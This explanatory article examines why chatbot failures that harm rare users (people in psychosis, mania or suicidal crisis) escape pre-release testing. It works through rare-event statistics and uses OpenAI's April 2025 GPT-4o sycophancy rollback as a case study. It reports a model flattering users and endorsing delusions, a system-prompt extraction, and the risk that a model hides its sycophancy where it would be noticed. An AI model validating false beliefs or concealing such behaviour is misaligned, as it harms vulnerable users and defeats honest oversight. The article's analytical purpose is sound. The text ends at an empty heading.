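# Rare users and rare conversations: chatbot failures that appear only after mass release

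## How chatbots are tested, and who uses them after release

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People mostly use it for everyday tasks such as looking up recipes, rewriting emails and getting help with homework. But doctors have described patients whose false beliefs grew during long exchanges with a chatbot, and families have sued over suicides that followed such exchanges. The people in these cases are a very small share of all users, and include people in suicidal crisis, minors, people prone to delusion, and people whose conversations run on for weeks. A developer can test a chatbot for months without encountering such a case, then hear of one after another after release.

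A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite plain evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It may include delusions, and often hallucinations, such as voices that nobody else hears. Mania is a state of abnormally raised mood and energy in which people typically sleep little, talk fast and take risks they would otherwise avoid. Severe mania can include psychosis. Newspapers use "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. The term is not a diagnosis, and it leaves open whether the chatbot caused the symptoms or the person was already ill and happened to be using one.

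### How a developer builds a chatbot

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build the model in stages. In pre-training, the model practices this prediction on an enormous quantity of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it does not consistently behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of good answers written by people or earlier models.

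OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt. The developer's system scores them, then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals, and OpenAI lists several: whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The developer must also decide how much each signal counts, which shapes the model's final behaviour.

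One way to measure whether users like a reply is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under it. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Training on approval can therefore push a model towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. Besides flattery, which is the mild form, OpenAI also counts validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. A model may be slightly sycophantic with everybody, and most people will find this merely irritating, while the serious harm falls on the few for whom agreement is dangerous.

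Testing continues after the first release. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small changes that staff had mostly tested one at a time, so the combination needed its own checks.

### The checks before release

In one document, OpenAI described its checks as of May 2025 and promised to change them. Other developers work in broadly similar ways.

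Testing starts with offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the new model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the prompts stay the same, staff can compare one version with the next, but they can find only the problems that someone thought to test for.

Experts then talk to the model to find problems that the automated scores miss. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers, so they are good at noticing a change of tone, but they are very different from a frightened person using the chatbot in the middle of the night.

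OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a release. In May 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users, people who want the model's help in doing harm, but they also covered answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, and for products that bring new risks, the company added red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour before anyone else does.

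The last test is the A/B test. The developer gives the new version to a small share of real users and compares their average behaviour with everyone else's: how often they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two replies they prefer, and how much they use the product. They are the first people in the testing process to use the model for their own reasons. If the averages look good, the developer releases the model to everyone, and from then on the evidence comes from production traffic, the real conversations people have with it. The full release can be quick; OpenAI took two days to roll out the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew the following week.

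### How many people, and how many messages

ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million by the end of April and said that a single default personality could not suit all of them. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million at its developer event in October 2025. The number passed 900 million in February 2026, and the company announced 1.2 billion in September 2026.

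These figures are only approximate counts of people. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that they counted logged-in users by their login credentials and logged-out visitors by browser cookies. Someone with two accounts counts twice, and so may someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody outside the company knows how large the overcount is, or when logged-out visitors were first included in the published totals, so part of the growth could come from a change of method. Even if the true figure were 900 million instead of 1.2 billion, the expected number of rare cases would fall by only a quarter, and the gap between the size of a test and the size of the public would hardly change.

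Message totals are scarcer. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which summarises a working paper by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, gives more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) records that in August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 3 billion messages a day across all ChatGPT plans and 700 million weekly users, which is a little over four messages a day for each weekly user. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would now send about 5 billion. The real number may be higher, because people use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users in a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

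Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study largely by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. By comparison, ChatGPT's users sent about 30,000 messages a second in mid-2025.

The working paper found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, a figure United Nations University cites to dispel the idea that ChatGPT is becoming people's therapist and companion. The figure is a fair description of the typical user, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 48 million messages.

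The same study left out under-18s and logged-out users, and OpenAI excluded under-18s from its 2026 usage figures too. The best public data on ChatGPT use therefore omits minors, one of the groups that matter most here. Among the adults it covers, users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. Psychotic illness commonly begins in the late teens or the twenties, so many people who fall ill for the first time will already be using a chatbot, though this overlap is not evidence that chatbots cause illness.

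### Rare users, rare conversations, rare outputs

A chatbot failure can involve a rare kind of user, a rare kind of conversation or a rare reply, and a test that works well for one of these may be useless for another.

A rare user is someone whose state or circumstances few other users share. For example, a man entering a first psychotic episode might ask whether number plates can carry coded messages. The question looks harmless, and a novelist might ask it in the same words. A playful answer that would amuse the novelist could confirm the man's belief that the plates on his street carry messages for him.

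A rare conversation is one that few people have, such as an exchange of several thousand messages over some weeks with memory, the feature that carries information from earlier chats into new ones, switched on. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, up to a length limit, so late in a very long exchange it works mostly from text that it and the user have produced. If the early replies treated an odd idea as a discovery, the later ones build on that. A test prompt of one or two sentences has no such history. The evidence from 2025 on the role of memory is modest. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company also conceded, in its first statement on the April update, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT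 change over time.

A rare output is a reply that the model hardly ever gives. For example, one student might ask an ordinary homework question and receive a string of abuse, while a thousand others ask the same question and get help. This can happen because chatbots normally choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured it for prompts asking how to make dangerous substances, and for many of them it was below 1% but not zero. If the researchers sent such a prompt often enough, the model would sometimes give usable instructions, even though it refused most of the time. They studied misuse rather than distress, but chance affects replies to prompts on any subject.

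The worst cases may well combine an unwell user, a long conversation and a rare reply. Unwell users are perhaps more likely than most to talk to a chatbot for weeks, and someone who sends ten thousand messages is more likely to receive a reply that the model rarely gives.

### Why a test can miss a failure

If a failure comes to light after release, would the developer have caught it by running ten times as many of the same trials beforehand?

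Jones and colleagues point out that even if test prompts are a perfectly fair sample of what users will send, a test can miss failures simply because real use involves so many more messages. A failure that occurs once in a million messages will almost certainly not appear in a thousand test prompts, but at 3 billion messages a day it will occur about 3,000 times.

Often, though, the sample contains the wrong people or the wrong conversations. A set of single-message prompts includes no month-long conversations, however large it is. A safety evaluation built around malicious users has little bearing on how a chatbot responds to someone who is sincere, polite and losing touch with reality. A test only in English would leave out more than half of ChatGPT's active users, who, according to OpenAI, now write mainly in other languages. Prompts collected from real users in an early trial help, but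 as Jones and colleagues note, they cannot keep up with changes in use. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI said that people had begun to turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen even a year before.

A failure can also occur during the trial and go unrecorded because nobody measured it. In spring 2025, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.

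OpenAI does not say how many users its A/B tests include, but 1% of the 500 million it had that April would be 5 million people. A group of that size is bound to include some who are psychotic, manic or suicidal. The test may therefore have included enough people, and the right people, and still missed the failure because the company looked at average approval and average use. A few hundred people in serious trouble can hardly change an average taken over millions. A user whose delusion the chatbot has just endorsed may also be delighted with the reply and press thumbs-up, which would count in the chatbot's favor.

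## What tests of limited size can show about rare failures

### The chance of seeing a failure at all

Suppose a chatbot fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others. Each message then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n messages all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a failure that occurs once in a million messages, a test of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of producing an example. A 95% chance would require three million messages. At the same failure rate, 800 million messages would contain 800 failures on average. ChatGPT's users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so they reached 800 million in under eight hours.

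| Failure rate | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages | 100,000 messages | 3 million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |

The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure. A test of a million messages has only a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. Tests that sample the same prompt repeatedly are usually far smaller. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives ten replies per prompt as an example of a reasonable number to sample. Ten replies have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a failure.

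### What a clean test rules out

A developer who has run n trials without a failure wants to know how high the failure rate, p, could still be. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

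By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their series of operations. It works well above about 30 trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 10 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%; after 1,000, both give 0.3%.

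A chatbot that produces no failures in a test of 1,000 messages could therefore still fail as often as 3 times in every 1,000, which at 2.5 billion messages a day would be 7.5 million failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, because 3/n is only an upper limit. The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests of 2,000 replies per model that typically produce no failures, either before or after fine-tuning, and so cannot show whether the fine-tuning helped. If one model failed once in 10,000 replies and another once in a million, there would be about a four in five chance that neither failed in such a test.

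Small tests are still useful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defends them for common failures, because a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. But a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Someone who thought failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely before the test would still give the worse rate a 44% chance after a clean run. For failures rarer than about 1 in 750, a single harmful reply among the 520 is stronger evidence than a clean run.

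### How an average hides a subgroup

An A/B test compares two groups of users, called arms, and its ability to detect rare failures depends on the number of people in each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that only these vulnerable users come to harm, and that an update raises each one's weekly chance of harm from 5% to 10%. Both harm rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

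An arm of 10,000 users will include about seven vulnerable people. The expected number of harms in a week is 0.35 with the old version (7 × 5%) and 0.7 with the new one (7 × 10%). The old version's arm will show no harm in 70% of such trials, and the new version's arm will show none in half. In about a third of trials, neither arm will show any harm.

To find the size that would work, the developer needs the harm rates across all users, which are 0.07% × 5% = 0.0035% and 0.07% × 10% = 0.007%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rare events, the number of users needed in each arm is then approximately

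16 × (average of the two rates) ÷ (difference between them)².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards. In this example, the formula gives 16 × 0.0000525 ÷ 0.000035², or about 690,000 users per arm (673,000 without the rounding). By the same method, Kaur gets 4,670 prompts per arm for detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The example needs a sample about 140 times larger because its rates are about 140 times lower.

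If the developer could test only vulnerable users, about 430 per arm would be enough. Because it cannot tell who is vulnerable, it would need arms of 690,000, each containing about 480 vulnerable people. Real measurements would be noisier, because any automated count of harms includes false alarms. If one in 1,000 of the users who are not vulnerable triggered a false alarm each week, the trial would need about 14 million people per arm.

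If the same update were released to 800 million people, it would raise the number of harms from 28,000 to 56,000 a week. A very large trial could reveal this before release. With 5 million users in each arm and no false alarms, the developer would expect 175 harms from the old version and 350 from the new one. That difference would be hard to miss if the trial counted harms.

Drug researchers call this problem effect modification, meaning that a drug's effect differs between groups of patients. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that a study that does not look for such differences will report only the average effect, which may hide a serious risk to one group.

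### Why messages are not independent trials

The formula for at least one failure holds only if messages are independent, but one person may send thousands of messages in the same state of mind. Test prompts are often not independent either, because their writers produce many variants of one template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. In one of Kaur's examples, 1,000 prompts in clusters of 25, with a ρ of only 0.1, are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but for a given failure rate, clustering always makes a test with no failures more likely and therefore less reassuring.

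The effect is greater when a few people run most of the risk. Imagine that one user in 100,000 gets a bad reply to every tenth message and nobody else ever does. If everybody sends the same number of messages, the overall rate is again one in a million. A test with one message from each of three million people would have a 95% chance of catching the failure. A test with 3,000 messages from each of 1,000 volunteers would have only a 1% chance, because the group would probably not include anyone at risk. After release to 800 million people, 8,000 of them would get bad replies repeatedly.

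Actual use is also uneven, though less extremely. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotional involvement such as loneliness or dependence. Most users in the sample kept to neutral or practical matters, while a small number produced a disproportionate share of the signs. Prompts also differ in how likely they are to produce a failure, so Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own elicitation probability and calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the total risk.

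Some failures need several rare conditions at once. Suppose that 0.07% of users are vulnerable, 1% of users have a very long conversation in a given week, and 1% of such conversations include a dangerous reply. The first figure is an actual estimate, and the other two are assumed for illustration. If the three conditions are unrelated, multiplying the rates gives 7 cases per 100 million users that week, or 56 people among 800 million.

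These conditions are probably related, though. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. If 20% of vulnerable users had a very long conversation, and 5% of those conversations included a dangerous reply, the total would be 5,600 people, not the 56 a developer would estimate by measuring each condition separately in ordinary users.

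### Rates per message, per user and per week

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mistaking the second figure for a share of users would give 80,000 affected people among 800 million weekly users, when the first figure implies 560,000.

Converting between the two requires the number of messages per person. The totals from United Nations University, 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users, give about 25 messages per user per week. So 10,000 users would send 250,000 messages in a week, of which 25 would show signs of psychosis or mania, three or four from each of seven people. The totals are a few months older than the percentages, and because the 0.01% is rounded, the number per person could be anywhere from about two to five.

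A rate per user cannot always be converted into a rate per message, because the two may be based on different criteria. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain either such indicators or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

A weekly figure also cannot be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly one. The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6%, if different people did each week. The weekly figure is a prevalence, so it includes people who have been ill for months as well as those who have just become ill. Hammad and colleagues prefer incidence, the number of new cases in a period, when investigating whether a product causes harm, because prevalence also depends on how long cases last.

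Test results also depend on the unit counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not state how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the per-response rate, which is the one that matters to users. Even a per-response rate can be too narrow for mental health. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk may be spread across many messages, so a system that scores one message at a time may miss them.

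### What drug trials miss

Medicine has long dealt with products that pass their trials and then harm a few of the people who use them. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 322 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,787, or 333 for rare-disease medicines, which were counted separately. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 1,787 people had could still affect 1 patient in 600.

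Long-term use gets even less testing. For medicines taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends at least 1,000 people in total, but only 100 who have taken the drug for a year. If none of those 100 has a problem that takes a year to develop, up to 3% of patients might still have it. The guideline gives no reason for its numbers.

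A ceiling may also be far above the rate at which an illness occurs anyway. Hammad and colleagues give the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months without a case of liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate is 1 in 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and the trial might not show it.

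RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection in infants, came into use in the United States in 1998. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, report that studies before licensing had found no association with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Studies after licensing found about one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed the condition, too few to be statistically significant, but the cases led to a recommendation to monitor for it after licensing. Fifteen reports to the national monitoring system led to the suspension of vaccination within a year.

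The manufacturer of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, ran a trial with about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. It had planned for at least 60,000 infants and expected only about eight cases of intussusception among them, counting both arms of the trial, if the vaccine was harmless. With so few cases, the trial could at best rule out a tenfold increase in risk. RotaTeq passed, but *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that after countries introduced it and a similar vaccine, Rotarix, monitoring in several of them found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants. The trials were too small to detect a risk below 1 in 10,000. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much greater than the risk.

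Chatbots have no equivalent system. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of conversations that users donated, notes that drugs must be monitored after approval and that nothing comparable covers health advice from language models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes a monitoring system for chatbots with separate baselines for different age groups, because longer sessions might indicate healthy interest in adults but dependency in adolescents.

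The comparison with drugs fails in some important respects. A chatbot can change every few weeks and adapts to what the user says, whereas a vaccine does not. The result from 70,000 infants applied to the infants who received RotaTeq afterwards. A developer that followed 70,000 chatbot users for a year would probably have replaced the model before the study ended, and each user would have had a different series of replies. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* argues that methods for monitoring medical products need adapting for systems that change continuously and depend on dialogue. The outcome is also harder to define, because a delusion may build up over months and have several causes, whereas intussusception has a clear case definition and most cases after RotaShield came within a week of vaccination. However, a chatbot developer often has an exact record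 of what the product did, which a vaccine manufacturer never has.

### When a larger sample does not help

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that the testers are counting the right thing. Kaur shows that if failures happen only in a kind of conversation that the test leaves out, a test of any length that finds no failures is compatible with any failure rate after release, even one close to 100%.

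Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is partly by design, because both sets imitate attackers. The comparison does not show how well they do that, but adding more prompts of the same kind would not make the sets more like ordinary use. A developer with 1,000 replies to malicious prompts and no failures could collect another million without a failure and lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.0003%, but that limit would still apply only to malicious prompts.

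A larger sample also does not make up for measuring the wrong thing. If 5 million trial users each gave one rating, the developer would learn the approval rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, but nothing about how many delusions the chatbot had endorsed.

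## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been popular with trial users, then withdrew it because it flattered people excessively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and those on the default model got a more sycophantic chatbot for up to five days before OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later put together a third from what its staff told them.

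### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update improved intelligence and personality. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle, so it did little else to explain it.

Users began complaining almost at once. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. Other examples were less serious. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had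 potential.

These examples cannot show how often the model behaved this way, because people choose which screenshots to post, and a screenshot may leave out earlier messages or personal settings that shaped the reply. Reports from people who met the flattery during ordinary tasks are better evidence that it was common. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking the model for comments on an outline and getting back "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and praise for her great instincts.

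Altman conceded on Sunday 27 April that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. This was the quickest fix available because it required no retraining. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new versions, which he had tricked the model into revealing. Goldman reports that the old version instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

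On Monday OpenAI started moving everyone back to the previous version of GPT-4o. That took about 24 hours, with free users going first.

### The change in training

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight it lost.

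An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each pass testing alone can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the training system scores each reply from 0 to 1 on the primary signal and on user approval. A frank reply gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Engineers then make two changes that each add ten percentage points to the weight of approval. With only one of them, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Staff who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. Over many comparisons like this, a small shift in the weights can greatly change how a model talks.

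Staff gave a similar account. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the teams who analyzed the update that Monday found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The obvious test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and see whether the flattery disappeared, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions doing this. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

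In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A person can like every reply in a conversation that leaves them worse off.

### Why each check passed the model

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

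OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those for behaviour, had looked good, but the company later admitted that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations focused mainly on malicious users, not on people asking for an opinion on a business plan.

The A/B test had the best chance of exposing the problem, since it put HH in front of real users. In a sense it did detect the flattery, but as a benefit. The test was a poor check on the training because OpenAI had used approval as a reward in training and then used much the same measure to choose among the candidates. If people like flattery, choosing the most popular candidate will tend to select the most flattering one.

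Trial users liked a model that the public then mocked. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the model to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then flopped. A flattering answer may win a single comparison, but people tire of flattery when it is in every answer. Or perhaps most users never disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the company has not said whether average approval fell after the release. If it did not fall, OpenAI learned of the failure from an articulate minority who posted their complaints in public.

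Accounts differ on how much the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says some of them felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the concern informally but never raised it in the formal review. If the employees are right, though, staff had identified the sycophancy before the release and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

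More evidence may emerge from OpenAI's records on sycophancy, which the attorneys general of 42 US states subpoenaed on 12 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The managers weighed favorable figures from users against the impressions of a few colleagues and released the model. OpenAI has since said this was the wrong decision. A sycophancy evaluation could have changed the decision. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were working on such an evaluation. It was not ready in time.

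The test could have been small. If HH gave wildly excessive praise in one reply out of 20, a sample of 100 replies would have had a 99% chance of including an example. Distinguishing that 5% rate from a rate of 1% in the earlier version would have taken about 300 replies from each version, by the formula for A/B tests of rare events. Both rates are guesses, but a fault that many users noticed over one weekend cannot have been very rare. OpenAI already had more than enough replies but lacked a score for flattery.

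Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made the same criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He wrote that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but he also asked what those tests would have shown. A sycophancy score doesn't block a release unless the company sets a threshold for it, and managers who overruled their own expert testers might have overruled a mediocre score too.

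A Georgetown Law brief treats the failure as part of a longer decline in safety work at OpenAI. In the year before the update, the company dissolved its team for controlling very advanced AI, and nearly half of its researchers on long-term safety reportedly left. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. These changes may reflect the company's priorities, but they explain little about HH. More time on the existing tests would not have revealed the flattery, because none of them measured it. The departures could have delayed the sycophancy evaluation, although the brief gives no evidence that they did.

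After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. These two measures would probably stop another update like HH. A third measure, an early "alpha" trial for users who volunteer to give feedback, would do less for people at serious risk, because few of them are likely to volunteer.

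### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back any further because GG had made gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was also one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic at most three days before the rollback. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, the very sycophantic model it replaced.

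Signs of trouble had already appeared under the spring updates. In March, Altman and other leaders received a flood of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. OpenAI's investigators examined conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore depended on users and their families to report such problems, and could not estimate from their messages how common the problems were.

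The episode resembles a medical experiment in which doctors give a drug, stop it and watch whether the symptoms come and go. Users had GG for about four weeks, then HH for a few days, then GG again. OpenAI could have learned a lot by counting conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent in each period. At the 0.07% weekly rate that it later estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 350,000 users would have shown them in the week of the update, so it had plenty of data. Neither of its accounts includes such a count.

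Even a careful count would have left doubts. No user had HH for more than about five days, and many of the delusions people have since described grew over weeks. OpenAI also changed the system prompt partway through. Both models being compared were sycophantic, so a small difference between them would not have shown that either was safe. A count in the A/B test would have avoided some of these problems, because OpenAI could have followed users of both versions over the same days.

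Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, saw the update as a turning point. In 2023 he had published an editorial on chatbots and delusions. *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, in The Decoder, reports that after April 2025 he received a wave of emails from users and families, and monthly views of the editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300. Emails and page views measure attention, not illness. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) places the rise in views between May and June, after the update had been withdrawn and while newspapers were covering the subject heavily, so press coverage may explain some or all of it. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion mattered little until researchers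 had tested it.

The rarer harm continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe users who returned to it for many hours a day through the spring and summer. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how common these crises were or how much GG contributed to them. In August, OpenAI replaced GG as the default with GPT-5, a less validating model.

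Users exposed HH in two days because its flattery was obvious and almost anyone could encounter it. GG had been in use for about a month, and no comparable outcry had forced OpenAI to withdraw it. A user whose delusion a chatbot confirms has no reason to complain, and nobody else sees the conversation unless the user shares it. A less obvious fault can also be harder to remove. Adler told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model would no longer praise soggy cereal cafés, but it could still agree with a frightened man that his neighbours were watching him.

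### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

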